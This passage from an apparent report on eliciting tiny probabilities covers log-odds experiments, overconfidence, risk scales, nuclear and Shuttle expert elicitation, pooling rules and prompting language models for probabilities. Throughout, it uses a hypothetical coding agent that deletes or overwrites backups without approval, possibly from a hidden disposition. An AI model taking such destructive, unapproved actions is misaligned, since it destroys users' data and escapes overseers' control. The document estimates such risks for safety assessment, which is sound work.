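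Now suppose a second tool reads the storage records and flags the same task, and its flag has a likelihood ratio of 100. That adds 2 to the log-odds, which rise to −1.05, a probability of about 8%. But the second ratio has to be estimated given that the first tool has already flagged the task. If both tools react to the same harmless event, such as a large file transfer, the second flag adds much less than 2.

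In *Reducing cognitive biases in probabilistic reasoning by the use of logarithm formats* (2011), Juslin, Nilsson and colleagues tested whether people find adding log-odds easier. They suspected that people intuitively combine numbers by adding or averaging, and so make mistakes when a problem requires multiplication. Thirty undergraduates solved 18 problems about medical tests in each of three formats, without pencil and paper. In the probability version, a student might read that 1% of people have a disease and that a test is positive for 90% of people with it and 30% of people without it, then estimate the chance that someone with a positive test is ill. The odds version gave prior odds of 1/100 and a likelihood ratio of 3/1, and the log-odds version gave −2 and 0.48.

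Half of the students learned only what the numbers meant, while the other half also learned the relevant form of Bayes' rule, with a worked example.

| Exactly correct answers | Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the numbers only | 1% | 20% | 21% |
| Bayes' rule explained as well | 3% | 53% | 85% |

In a second experiment, 36 students received no explanation of the rule but saw the correct answer after each of 180 practice problems. On 60 further problems, the median error was about 14 percentage points for students working in probabilities, 2 for those working in odds and 1 for those working in log-odds.

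It is fairer to compare log-odds with odds than with probabilities, because the researchers had already reduced two of the three probabilities to a single likelihood ratio in both the odds and log-odds formats. That reduction could account for most of the improvement over probabilities, but the step from 53% to 85% suggests that addition itself helps. Juslin and colleagues call the improvement "nominal", because a student can add −2 and 0.48 without understanding what −1.52 means, and they don't present log-odds as a practical cure for errors. The base rates also ranged up to 50%, so few of the events in the problems were at all rare.

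In the coding agent's case, software can do the addition, but a person still has to supply the starting log-odds and the likelihood ratios. The experiments with ready-made numbers did not test how well people do that.

### Too cautious about chips

Older experiments asked people for the updated belief itself. In one at the University of Michigan, 15 students tried to work out which of two kinds of bag an experimenter was drawing poker chips from. One kind held 70 red chips and 30 blue, the other held 30 red and 70 blue, and both were equally likely at the start. Five students answered by dividing 100 washers between two pegs, five gave odds aloud, and five moved a pointer along a logarithmic scale of odds.

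All three groups were far too cautious, though the group using the logarithmic scale came closest to the correct odds. The researchers summarized each group's answers by the mix of chips that would have made them correct, which was 55–45 for the group using washers, 56–44 for the group giving odds aloud and 57–43 for the group using the logarithmic scale. Suppose the draws so far include eight more red chips than blue. The correct odds in favor of the mostly red bag are (70/30)^8, or about 880 to 1. By this summary, a typical student would have given about 5 to 1 with the washers, 7 to 1 aloud and 10 to 1 on the logarithmic scale.

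Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, found the same ranking in three experiments. People usually revised their beliefs less than Bayes' rule requires, and they came closest to it when they estimated odds on a logarithmic scale. One reason may be that probabilities have an upper limit, whereas odds can keep growing. Someone who has already put 95 of 100 washers on one peg has only five left to reflect further evidence. Du Charme (1969), in *A Response Bias Explanation of Conservative Human Inference*, also looked for the cause in how people respond, and the dot experiment in the previous section suggested the same cause.

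When the Michigan students moved on to bags with a 60–40 split, three of the five who spoke their odds and four of the five who used the logarithmic scale reported the ratio of red to blue chips drawn so far instead of the odds. After 12 red and 8 blue chips, that ratio is 1.5 to 1, while the correct odds are about 5 to 1. The researchers gave up on analyzing those data. An engineer could make the same mistake by reporting the ratio of failed to successful test runs when asked for the odds that a claim is true.

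### Too sure of facts

People err in the opposite direction when they judge how much they know. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1977), in *Knowing with Certainty*, asked people to choose the more likely of two answers and then state the odds that they had chosen correctly. Some questions were about which of two causes of death was more common in the United States, and others tested general knowledge. Someone who gives odds of 100 to 1 should be wrong on about 1% of those answers.

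| Stated odds of being right | Errors if the odds were accurate | Actual errors, causes of death | Actual errors, general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 47% | 47% |
| 1.5 to 1 | 40% | 43% | 44% |
| 2 to 1 | 33% | 36% | 37% |
| 3 to 1 | 25% | 29% | 24% |
| 5 to 1 | 17% | 30% | 24% |
| 10 to 1 | 9% | 34% | 26% |
| 20 to 1 | 5% | 28% | 15% |
| 50 to 1 | 2% | 32% | 17% |
| 100 to 1 | 1% | 27% | 20% |
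| 1,000 to 1 | 0.1% | 19% | 12% |
| 10,000 to 1 | 0.01% | 13% | 11% |
| 100,000 to 1 | 0.001% | 15% | 8% |
| 1,000,000 to 1 | 0.0001% | 10% | 6% |

The stated odds were roughly right up to about 3 to 1. Beyond that, they no longer matched how often people were right. At a million to one, people were wrong once in 10 answers about causes of death and once in about 17 on general knowledge, so they understated their chance of error by a factor of 60,000 to 100,000. High odds were also common, with nearly half of the causes-of-death answers counted in the table given odds of 100 to 1 or more. Participants were also willing to bet money on their confidence.

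People were right more often when they stated higher odds, but while the stated odds rose by a factor of a million, the actual odds of being right rose only about 8-fold for causes of death and 14-fold for general knowledge.

Fischhoff and colleagues also found overconfidence with other response formats, so the odds format doesn't explain all of this. In *Odds Versus Probabilities for Categorical Events*, 50 participants gave somewhat more extreme answers in odds than in probabilities, but the difference was small and came largely from the coarse start of the odds scale, which jumped from 1:1 to 2:1. Their answers were too extreme in both formats, given how often they were right.

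The chip and quiz results are consistent with each other if odds and logarithmic scales make extreme answers easier to give. This would make people more accurate when they have strong evidence of known quality but underreact to it, and less accurate when they already overrate what they know. An engineer who gives a credence of one in a million that the coding agent has a hidden disposition to delete backups is in much the same position as the quiz participants. The number depends on whether the engineer's whole picture of the agent is right, and the engineer has no equivalent of the chip bag's known composition to check it against.

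### Magnifying the range below 1%

The magnifier scale is a linear scale from 0 to 100% with a magnifying glass drawn over the range from 0 to 1%. Inside the glass, the spacing is logarithmic. Woloshin and colleagues introduced it in 2000 to measure how patients perceive health risks.

The developers tested the magnifier scale on 100 veterans and family members and 107 university staff and students. Everyone judged the same six events on four scales: the magnifier, a linear scale labeled with words, a linear scale labeled with numbers, and "1 in x". They repeated the task about two weeks later. The median estimate for the chance of parenting sextuplets was 1 in 100,000 on the magnifier and 1 in 100 on its linear counterpart. For likely events, such as catching a cold in the next year, the magnifier made no difference.

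To check validity, the developers compared participants' direct rankings of the six events with the rankings implied by their answers. The correlation was 0.72 for the magnifier, about the same as for the linear scales. Reliability, measured as the correlation between answers given two weeks apart, was only 0.55, also similar to the linear scales. The "1 in x" scale did worse than the others on validity, reliability and ease of use, and the developers concluded that people find it very difficult. This is further evidence against asking people to fill in the x.

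The magnifier appears to lower people's answers for likely events too, despite the claim that it doesn't affect them. *Comparing the Standard Rating Scale and the Magnifier Scale* (Gurmankin, Helweg-Larsen and colleagues, 2005) reports three studies in which each person used only one of the two scales. In the first, 463 undergraduates judged both likely and unlikely events, and those who used the magnifier gave lower answers for both. The second found the same for likely events among 105 undergraduates. In the third, 222 patients with high blood pressure at a veterans' hospital in Philadelphia estimated their chances of having a heart attack or a stroke, and those who used the magnifier gave lower estimates. Gurmankin and colleagues advise against using the magnifier for likely events.

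In their first study, half of the students also received figures for the risks, and among these students the choice of scale made no difference. A response scale seems to have the most influence on people who have little other information. People estimating the probability of rare AI failures usually lack such figures, so the choice of scale may affect their answers. Giving them relevant test results may improve their estimates more than redesigning the scale would.

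In the largest of these experiments, reported in *Measuring Subjective Probabilities*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) put 18 questions about dying, catching flu and other health outcomes to 5,366 respondents from a panel representative of the Dutch population. A third typed a percentage, a third clicked on a line from 0 to 100%, and a third clicked on the line and then chose again in a different kind of magnifier, a box that enlarged half a percentage point on either side of the click.

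Bruine de Bruin and Carman were mainly interested in answers of exactly 0%, 50% and 100%. Many people who answer 50% mean "I have no idea", and an answer of 0% may stand for anything from one in a thousand to one in a billion. These three values made up 31% of typed answers but only 5% of answers on either visual scale. Part of the drop is an artifact, because the software recorded clicks to two decimal places and few people clicked on exactly 50.00%. With answers rounded to whole percentages, the shares were 32% for typing, 15% for the plain line and 20% for the magnifier.

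The three methods were about equally valid. Answers about dying within ten or twenty years correlated with age, illness and visits to specialists, and answers about flu correlated with whether people went on to get a flu shot. In the few cases where the methods differed significantly, the visual scales did better than typing. Respondents rated the survey slightly higher with the plain line than with the magnifier (3.42 against 3.35 out of 5), and Bruine de Bruin and Carman recommend the plain line.

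That recommendation makes sense for flu but doesn't extend to one-in-a-million failures. Both visual scales had two decimal places, so the smallest answer above zero was 0.01%, a hundred times one in a million.

For rare events, a better model is a two-step procedure that Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Maurer tested in 2011. Everyone first answered on a plain line, and only people who answered between 0 and 1% saw a follow-up question that enlarged that range. According to Bruine de Bruin and Carman, this reduced the number of 0% answers, separated small probabilities more finely and improved predictions of people's attitudes and reported behavior. Because respondents see the enlarged range only after choosing an answer within it, it can't lower their estimates of likely events.

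### Misreading logarithmic axes

A logarithmic scale only works if people understand what a step along it means, and many don't. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey of professional ecologists in which 93% correctly interpreted graphs with linear scales, but only 56% correctly interpreted those with two logarithmic scales. Third- and fourth-year engineering students have also had trouble with logarithmic plots, especially with negative exponents such as 10^−4. A form that asks the coding agent's developers to choose between 10^−5 and 10^−6 therefore requires a skill that even technical staff may lack.

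Sutherland and colleagues looked for a remedy in experiments with 2,699 members of the British public. They used risk matrices, which are grids with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other. Each step on an axis meant a fivefold increase, as in the likelihood categories of the UK's National Risk Register. In the second experiment, 1,273 people read about two flood risks and answered 18 questions that required comparing them, such as which of two measures had reduced a risk more. Some people saw steps labeled 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, while others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. Both groups read in the instructions that each level was five times the one before.

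People with the multiplying labels averaged 10.4 correct answers, against 7.6 for those with labels of 1 to 5. They still did better after the researchers left out the questions whose answers could be read straight off the new labels. They did slightly worse at reporting a risk's level, perhaps because the labels were unfamiliar. Making the grid's cells grow with the values had a much smaller effect. Sutherland and colleagues tested how people read risks, not how they estimate them, but a scale for estimating should probably also show the quantity at every step, rather than just telling people once that the scale multiplies.

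### Smaller answers and accurate answers

To assess the "validity" of the magnifier, its developers checked whether people ranked events consistently, and Bruine de Bruin and Carman checked whether answers correlated with health and behavior. Neither check compared answers with true probabilities, so neither could detect an error in the overall level. If every respondent's answer were ten times too low, the ranking and the correlations would stay the same. Gurmankin and colleagues found that the magnifier lowered patients' estimates for heart attack and stroke, but this alone could not show whether the group with the magnifier or the group without it was closer to the truth.

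If one person in 100 had sextuplets, most of us would know several such families, so the magnifier's 1 in 100,000 must be nearer the truth than the linear scale's 1 in 100. But this doesn't prove that the magnifier helped people express what they believed. It lowers answers in general, and for an event that rare, lowering the answer by almost any amount improves it. The same reduction would make the estimate worse if the coding agent's failure rate were really 1 in 1,000 and an engineer's first thought had been 1 in 500.

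The chip, quiz and medical-test experiments had correct answers, but none involved estimating the frequency of a rare event. The dot experiment did, down to 1 in 10,000, but it didn't use a logarithmic scale. The replication proposed in the previous section could test whether a logarithmic scale improves accuracy or only lowers all the answers. It would need to add such a scale and more events with known frequencies, from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 million, and score the answers about those events by how many factors of ten they missed by. The scale's effect on accuracy is still unknown, so for now the best reason to use one is that it lets people report small values.

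### A band first, then a number

The form below for the coding agent applies these findings. The respondent picks a tenfold range, enters a number within it, and then sees what that number means. In this example, the respondent has picked 100 to 1,000 and entered 400.

> **1.** Out of 100 million tasks, in how many will the agent delete or overwrite a backup without approval? Choose a range.
>
> - fewer than 1
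> - 1 to 10
> - 10 to 100
> - 100 to 1,000
> - 1,000 to 10,000
> - 10,000 to 100,000
> - 100,000 to 1 million
> - 1 million to 10 million
> - more than 10 million
>
> **2.** What is your best estimate within that range? 400
>
> **3.** This is 1 in 250,000 tasks, or 0.0004%. At 100 million tasks a year, it would happen about 400 times a year, or eight times a week. An answer ten times lower would mean 40 times a year, and one ten times higher would mean 4,000. Do you want to keep 400 or change it?

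The ranges are equal steps on a logarithmic scale, but the respondent sees only counts, not negative exponents. Someone who chooses "fewer than 1" should get a second list that continues downward, from "0.1 to 1" to "less than 0.001". In step 2, an open box is better than a ready-made midpoint, because the obvious middle of 100 to 1,000 is 550, while the middle on a logarithmic scale is about 316. Step 3 gives the respondent a chance to notice that eight deletions a week is not what they had in mind. Saving both the first and final answers is useful because, if many people change theirs by a factor of ten or more, the question or the form needs work.

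Like the scales in Slovic and Monahan's studies, the list may pull unsure respondents toward its middle, which here is 1,000 to 10,000. A company can measure this effect by giving half its respondents a list that starts at "fewer than 0.01" and ends at "more than 100,000". This second list also has nine options, but its middle one is 10 to 100. If the median answer falls by a factor of 100, as the middle does, respondents are choosing by position on the list. Respondents who already have a count in mind can enter it directly in the box.

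For a credence, such as the probability that the agent has a hidden disposition to delete backups, the form should start with a percentage and show the smaller ranges only to people who answer below 1%. The restatement should then describe how often the person would expect to be wrong. A person who enters 1 in 10,000 would read: "If you made 10,000 separate claims with this much confidence, you would expect one of them to be false." People who said "10,000 to 1" in the quiz were wrong more than once in every ten answers, and most of them would probably have hesitated at that sentence.

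## Drawing small probabilities from experts

People tend to treat a very unlikely event as impossible until someone asks about it, and then they give it too much weight. Morris (2023) calls this a "Heisenberg effect" because asking about the probability changes the answer (*Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, written with the Forecasting Research Institute). An engineer who has never thought about the coding agent deleting backups acts as if the rate were zero. When asked for a figure, the same engineer may choose 1 in 100,000 because it sounds tiny, though that rate would mean 1,000 deletions a year.

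Morris explains that some advocates of the precautionary principle argue that if forecasters can't reliably tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, we should treat a forecast of 0.000001% as if it were 0.001%. For the coding agent, that would mean preparing for 1,000 deletions a year when the forecast is one.

Risk analysts try to get around the problem by replacing the hard question with several easier ones. One of the most practical guides is Seaver and Stillwell's *Procedures for Using Expert Judgment to Estimate Human Error Probabilities* (1983). They wrote it for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which needed probabilities for mistakes by power plant operators, such as misreading a display. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island had drawn attention to such mistakes, and measuring how often they happened in working plants would have been slow and very expensive.

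### Comparing with events of known frequency

In the simplest procedure, the analyst asks an expert whether the event is more or less likely than each of several reference events with known frequencies. Suppose the company's logs show that the coding agent overwrites a colleague's changes in 1 task in 10,000 and publishes a password in 1 task in 2 million. If an engineer judges that the likelihood of the agent deleting backups falls between these two, the engineer has narrowed the estimate to a 200-fold range without naming a number. More reference events can narrow it further.

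Reference events should resemble the event in question. Seaver and Stillwell considered using causes of death to calibrate estimates of operator error, but warned that this might force experts to judge things they know little about. They preferred to use carefully chosen operator errors as references, even if experts had to estimate the probabilities of those errors directly. Another drawback of using lightning as a reference for the coding agent is that people usually quote its risk per year or per lifetime, not per task.

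In paired comparison, experts give no numbers at all. Each expert sees two events at a time and says which is more likely, without the option of calling them equal. The method then uses disagreement among the experts to measure how far apart the events are. If 10 out of 20 experts say that A is more likely than B, the two events are level. If 15 say so, A leads by 0.67, because 75% of a normal distribution lies below the point 0.67 standard deviations above its mean. If 19 say so, A leads by 1.64. An event's average lead over the other events is its scale value, s. The analyst converts it to a probability, p, with the formula

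log p = a × s + b

Two events with known probabilities are enough to find a and b. Suppose the agent edits a file outside its task in 1 of every 100 tasks, and this event has a scale value of 1.5. Suppose it also overwrites a colleague's changes in 1 of every 10,000 tasks, and that event has a scale value of 0.5. With base-10 logarithms, a is 2 and b is −5. If deleting backups has a scale value of −0.4, log p is −5.8, so p is about 1 in 630,000.

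This estimate is fragile. If one more of the 20 experts picked backup deletion in every comparison, the estimate would roughly double. It is also lower than the probabilities of both known events, so it depends on the straight line continuing past them. Seaver and Stillwell recommend using known events near both ends of the range, and they describe the evidence for the logarithmic formula as weak.

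Unanimous answers can also distort the scale. Experts would presumably all say that the agent is more likely to delete a backup when there is no confirmation prompt, and their agreement would put the two events far apart even if their rates differed by only 10%. Seaver and Stillwell therefore advise against pairing events that differ in a single condition. The number of comparisons also grows quickly. Twenty events make 190 pairs, though comparing each event only with five of them chosen as standards reduces this to 85.

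When few experts or little time is available, Seaver and Stillwell suggest asking for ratios. The expert ranks the events roughly by likelihood and then says how many times as likely each one is as the next. If the probability of one event is known, the analyst can calculate the others from the ratios. Suppose an engineer says that overwriting a colleague's changes is 5 times as likely as deleting a whole project folder, and that deleting a folder is 20 times as likely as deleting a backup. If overwriting is known to happen in 1 task in 10,000, the estimate for backup deletion is 1 in a million. As a check, the analyst can also ask for the ratio between the first event and the last. If the engineer says 1,000 instead of 100, at least one of the ratios has to be revised.

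Most of the evidence for comparisons concerns more common events. Seaver and Stillwell cite a 1978 study by Lichtenstein and colleagues, in which people could generally tell which of two events was more likely if one was at least twice as likely as the other, but were not very good at saying how many times more likely it was. This supports paired comparison more than ratios. Seaver and Stillwell admit that their procedures were not well tested. *Evaluation of the use of expert judgment to estimate human error probabilities* reports that a follow-up trial by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission assessed the practicality, acceptability and usefulness of paired comparison and direct estimation.

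The Forecasting Research Institute planned to test much smaller probabilities. According to Morris, the test would examine whether top forecasters with good incentives can judge tiny probabilities without contradicting themselves, and whether they are accurate in simulated worlds where researchers know the true answer. The institute was also trying out new ways of asking, such as having people say whether a risk is higher or lower than that of being struck by lightning. The post announced this work but reported no results, so the case for using comparisons with one-in-a-million events relies on extrapolating from events that are much easier to judge.

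### Breaking a failure into stages

Decomposition splits a rare event into a series of more likely steps. The expert estimates the probability of each step given that the earlier ones have happened, and the analyst multiplies these probabilities together. For the coding agent, the steps could be as follows.

| Stage | Probability, given the earlier stages | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| The task runs into a credential mismatch | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
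| The agent tries to fix it by deleting storage | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| The storage holds backups that the agent has permission to delete | 1 in 5 | 1 in 500,000 |
| No confirmation prompt or delay stops the deletion | 1 in 2 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Nobody has to judge a probability below 1 in 10,000. The company can count credential mismatches in its logs and set up mismatches in a test environment to see what the agent does, so fewer stages depend on judgment.

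An expert can easily overlook the phrase "given the earlier stages". Suppose half of all deletion requests go through an interface that imposes a delay, so the expert enters 1 in 2 for the last stage. In the PocketOS case, full permissions and an interface without a delay occurred together. If they usually do, the last probability should be close to 1 given the third stage, and the product should be nearly twice as high.

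Errors also compound. If the estimates for all four stages are too low by a factor of 2, their product is too low by a factor of 16. Independent errors partly cancel. If each estimate is typically off by a factor of 2 in either direction, the product is typically off by about a factor of 4. But one person's errors are unlikely to be independent. Someone who trusts the agent too much will probably be too optimistic at every stage that depends on its behavior.

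Estimating the individual stages more carefully cannot fix the error caused by a missing path. Suppose the agent sometimes deletes backups to free up space. One task in 2,000 fills the disk, and in 1 of every 250 such tasks the agent deletes a backup without approval. This path alone has a probability of 1 in 500,000, so the true failure rate is about 3 in a million, and there are 300 deletions a year instead of 100. The total would be too low by a factor of three even if all four figures in the table were correct. An omission always lowers the total, because no path can have a negative probability.

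An analyst can partly allow for unlisted paths by estimating what share of all deletions would come from them. If that share is half, the analyst should double the total for the listed paths. The estimate is a guess, but omitting it is equivalent to assuming the share is zero.

### Twelve experts on pipe breaks

The nuclear industry has used all of these ideas together. A loss-of-coolant accident is a leak that drains a reactor's cooling system faster than the plant's normal water supply can refill it. US rules required every plant to be able to cope with a complete break of its largest pipe. Before revising these rules, regulators wanted to know how often to expect breaks of different sizes. They could not estimate this by counting past breaks, because no pipe in the most safety-critical class had ever broken badly enough to cause such an accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Estimating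 Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* (2008) describes how 12 experts produced the estimates.

The staff first rehearsed the process on themselves. They then chose 12 panelists from a pool of 55 candidates. Each panelist had at least 25 years of relevant experience, and the group was drawn from plant operators, manufacturers, consultancies, research laboratories and European regulators. The panel agreed on definitions, six sizes of break and a list of what could cause them. It also defined base cases, which were specific pipe systems under specific conditions. Four members calculated how often these would fail, two mainly from operating records and two mainly from models of how cracks grow.

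Each expert then picked out the pipe systems, materials and kinds of damage that mattered most, chose a suitable base case, and estimated, as a ratio, how much more or less often each of these would cause an accident than the base case. For every ratio they gave a middle value, with a 50% chance that the truth was higher, and upper and lower bounds, with a 5% chance that the truth lay beyond each. They also had to write down their reasons. Interviewers met each expert separately for a day, and the experts could revise their answers afterwards and again after a group meeting.

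A training exercise had tested how well the experts could judge their own uncertainty. They and some of the staff gave ranges that were meant to contain the correct answer 90% of the time. When asked how many American men were 65 or older, 82% gave a range that contained the answer. Only 61% of the ranges for the rates of six chronic illnesses among these men contained the answer, compared with 71% or 72% for ratios of illness rates between age groups. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took the improvement as support for asking about ratios, although a gain of about ten percentage points on one set of questions is weak evidence. The analysts later widened the ranges of the panelists who seemed most overconfident.

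The table shows the combined estimates for pressurized water reactors, one of the two types studied. The frequencies are per reactor per year.

| Break wider than | 5th percentile | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ inch | 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 260 | 1 in 140 | 1 in 43 |
| 7 inches | 1 in 71 million | 1 in 3.2 million | 1 in 630,000 | 1 in 160,000 |
| 31 inches | 1 in 29 billion | 1 in 830 million | 1 in 34 million | 1 in 12 million |

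The 95th percentile is about 33 times the 5th for the smallest breaks and about 2,300 times the 5th for the largest. These ranges reflect a typical panelist's uncertainty. The panelists also disagreed with one another, in some cases by several orders of magnitude, though they mostly agreed about which pipes and processes were dangerous.

Only the panel's estimates for the smallest breaks can be checked against operating records. For boiling water reactors, the panel's mean was 6.5 in 10,000 per year, compared with 5.5 in 10,000 in the records. For pressurized water reactors, the panel's mean was twice the recorded frequency. Most of the accidents in pressurized water reactors were ruptured steam generator tubes. Without them, the panel's figure was five times the recorded one, because the experts expected a known type of cracking to cause more failures. Where the panel and the records roughly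 agree, this is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, since many panelists had started from the same records. The estimates for larger breaks are almost impossible to check, because a country with 100 reactors would need 10,000 years to accumulate a million reactor-years.

The study also intentionally excluded several paths to a leak, including earthquakes, stuck valves, dropped crane loads and deliberate violations of safety rules. Some of these vary too much from plant to plant for a general estimate, and a separate study covered earthquakes. But treating 1 in 34 million as the total frequency of such large leaks would be the missing-path mistake.

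### Managers and engineers on the Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle has a track record, which the pipe study lacks. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the loss of the Challenger in 1986. In his appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle*, he wrote that estimates of the risk of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the high figures, and management gave the very low ones. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

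Feynman also described an estimate of the failure rate of solid-fuel rockets that started from a safety officer's count of 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 24. He thought 1 in 50 might be fairer for mature rockets, and that special care might bring the risk below 1 in 100 but probably not to 1 in 1,000.

NASA flew the Shuttle 135 times before ending the program in 2011, and lost two orbiters, Challenger and Columbia. If the risk had been 1 in 100 on every flight, the chance of at least two losses would have been 39%. At 1 in 100,000, the chance would have been just under one in a million. Late in the program, NASA analysts used what they had since learned to recalculate the risk of earlier flights. They estimated roughly 1 in 10 for the first flights and 1 in 90 for the last ones, so even the engineers had probably been too optimistic about the early years.

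The record shows that an estimate based on past failures can be far better than one based on confidence in an organization, but the true risk was never close to one in a million, so the record isn't evidence that engineers can estimate risks that small.

Seaver and Stillwell report that medical experts tend to overestimate the likelihood of events with severe consequences, but NASA's managers underestimated the risk of the Shuttle. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission trained its panel, it gave the example of a manager who underestimates the risk of a hazardous activity, and called this kind of wishful thinking relatively uncommon. The Shuttle case suggests that it can still lower an estimate by a factor of 1,000. A company estimating its coding agent's failure rate should collect answers privately from the people who read the transcripts, before anyone in management mentions a number.

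### Pooling answers that differ by factors of ten

Discussion does not always bring experts closer to agreement. Morris reports that participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament disagreed nearly as much at the end as at the start on the questions that most divided them. When answers differ this much, the rule for combining them into one figure can affect the result more than any single answer does.

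Suppose five experts estimate how many of the coding agent's 100 million tasks will end in a deletion, and they answer 1, 10, 50, 1,000 and 100,000. The median is the middle answer, 50. The arithmetic mean is the sum divided by five, or 20,212. For the geometric mean of odds, the analyst converts each answer to odds, multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back to a number of tasks, which gives 138. For events this rare, the geometric mean of the probabilities is practically the same.

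| Answers per 100 million tasks | Median | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 10, 50, 1,000 and 100,000 | 50 | 20,212 | 138 |
| Highest answer falls to 10,000 | 50 | 2,212 | 87 |
| Lowest answer falls to 0.001 | 50 | 20,212 | 35 |
| Lowest answer falls to 0 | 50 | 20,212 | 0 |

The arithmetic mean depends almost entirely on the most pessimistic expert, and the median ignores how extreme the outer answers are. The geometric mean gives a tenfold difference the same weight whether it is upward or downward.

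Seaver and Stillwell recommend the geometric mean of odds. That makes sense if all five experts are making noisy estimates of the same rate and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. But if only one expert understands the agent and nobody knows which, each answer has a one-in-five chance of being right, and the expected number of deletions is the arithmetic mean of the five answers. A company deciding how much to spend on prevention should care about that number, even though four of the five experts expect far fewer deletions.

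The Shuttle estimates show how much the choice of pooling method can matter. Pooling 1 in 100 with 1 in 100,000 gives about 1 in 3,100 by the geometric mean of odds and 1 in 200 by the arithmetic mean. The actual loss rate was 1 in 68, so the arithmetic mean was much closer. One case can't show which method is better in general, since the geometric mean would have been closer if the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 had been nearly right.

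In the pipe study, the pooling rule affected the results more than any other choice the analysts tested. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission used geometric means for its main estimates, partly because they were close to the panel's medians. Arithmetic means gave significantly higher group means and 95th percentiles. Each panelist's own mean gave full weight to the bad possibilities that panelist considered, but the geometric mean across panelists gave less weight to bad possibilities that only some of them believed in. The Commission declined to recommend one set of figures for every purpose, and its staff also considered the alternatives when choosing a new break size for the rules.

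The tournament's forecasts show the same sensitivity on a larger scale. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* (Grilo, 2024) converts forecasts of human extinction by 2100 into yearly risks and pools them in several ways, excluding answers of exactly zero.

| Cause of extinction | Forecasts | Zeros | Median | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 157 | 5 | 0.0287% | 0.165% | 0.0136% |
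| AI | 163 | 7 | 0.0129% | 0.120% | 0.00548% |
| Nuclear weapons | 161 | 10 | 0.00128% | 0.0208% | 0.000937% |
| Natural causes except disease | 159 | 9 | 0.0000641% | 0.00840% | 0.0000469% |

Across pooling rules, the highest figure is 12 times the lowest for extinction from any cause and 179 times the lowest for natural causes. Individual forecasts varied far more; for AI, the 95th percentile of the nonzero forecasts was 489,000 times the 5th. Grilo concludes that the forecasters' optimism or pessimism matters much more than the pooling rule. That is true of the individual forecasts, but someone who needs a single figure for AI still has to choose between rules whose results differ by a factor of 22.

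Forecasts of exactly zero are a separate problem. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other participants answered. Grilo calls these forecasts unreasonable, because nobody can be infinitely confident that humanity will survive, and supposes that the forecasters meant "astronomically low". Most of the zeros came from superforecasters, including six of the seven zeros for AI.

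Leaving the zeros out has the opposite fault, because it removes the most optimistic people. If the lowest of the five coding-agent answers had been zero and the analyst had dropped it, the geometric mean would have risen from 138 to 473. Replacing zeros with a small number avoids this, but the result then depends on the number chosen. For AI extinction, replacing the seven zeros with the lowest nonzero forecast, about 1 in 8 trillion a year, would more than halve the geometric mean, to about 0.0023%. Replacing them with 1 in 10^20 would cut it to about a fifth of its original value. In both cases the arithmetic mean would fall by only 4%, and the median would move a few places down the ranking.

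It is better to discourage experts from answering zero than to adjust zeros afterward. When an expert enters zero, the form can ask for the highest number of deletions they find believable, then for their best estimate below that. If they still insist on zero, the analyst should include it when calculating the median and arithmetic mean, and report how many experts gave that answer.

Before pooling the answers, the company should ask the expert who answered 100,000 to explain why. If the expert saw a path that the others missed, such as the agent deleting backups to free up space, the others can revise their answers. If the expert misread the unit, correcting the answer may lower the arithmetic mean by a factor of 100. The company should publish all five answers next to the pooled figures.

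## Asking language models for small probabilities

The company could also put its question to a language model, either the one inside the coding agent or an unrelated one. A model costs little to consult, and it can answer the same question hundreds of times in separate conversations, with no memory of its earlier answers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes promising results from some recent work, in which models playing the role of experts gave risk estimates that correlated highly with those of human experts or with known values. But, as with the magnifier scale, a high correlation doesn't show that the estimates are at the right overall level.

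### Three numbers from one model

Suppose the company describes to a model a task with a credential mismatch and asks whether the coding agent will delete a backup. The company can get a probability from the model in three ways, and each measures something different.

A verbalized probability is one the model states in its text, such as "0.0001%". The model generates this figure the same way it generates any other text, so the number may come from reasoning about the agent, a figure in the training data, or a tendency to choose round numbers.

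A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each position it computes a probability, called a token probability, for every token that could come next. If the company asks for a yes or a no, it can read off the probability of "Yes". With ordinary sampling, a value of one in a million means that the model would start its answer with "Yes" in about one conversation out of a million, which describes the model's answers and not the backups. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) states that post-training, the later stage in which developers reward preferred responses, makes token probabilities overconfident.

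Responses other than "Yes" can also mean yes. *Sample What You Say* (2026) defines the probability of an outcome as the sum of the probabilities of all responses that express it. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 in a million, "yes" has 0.3 in a million and "It probably will" has 2 in a million, the total is 2.9 in a million, nearly five times the probability of "Yes" alone.

The sampled share is the fraction of repeated answers that are "yes". It estimates the same total, but 1,000 answers can't reveal a share much below 1 in 1,000. The sampled share measures how consistently the model answers, not how often the agent fails. If the model always answers "no", the share is zero whether the agent deletes backups in one in 100 tasks or one in a million.

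These numbers can differ widely even within one model. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found that models could describe the spread of answers in a human survey fairly well, but gave nearly the same answer every time when asked to respond as individuals. Asking for the description instead more than halved the error. *Failure to Mix* (2025) found that models also have trouble following prompts that tell them how often to give each answer.

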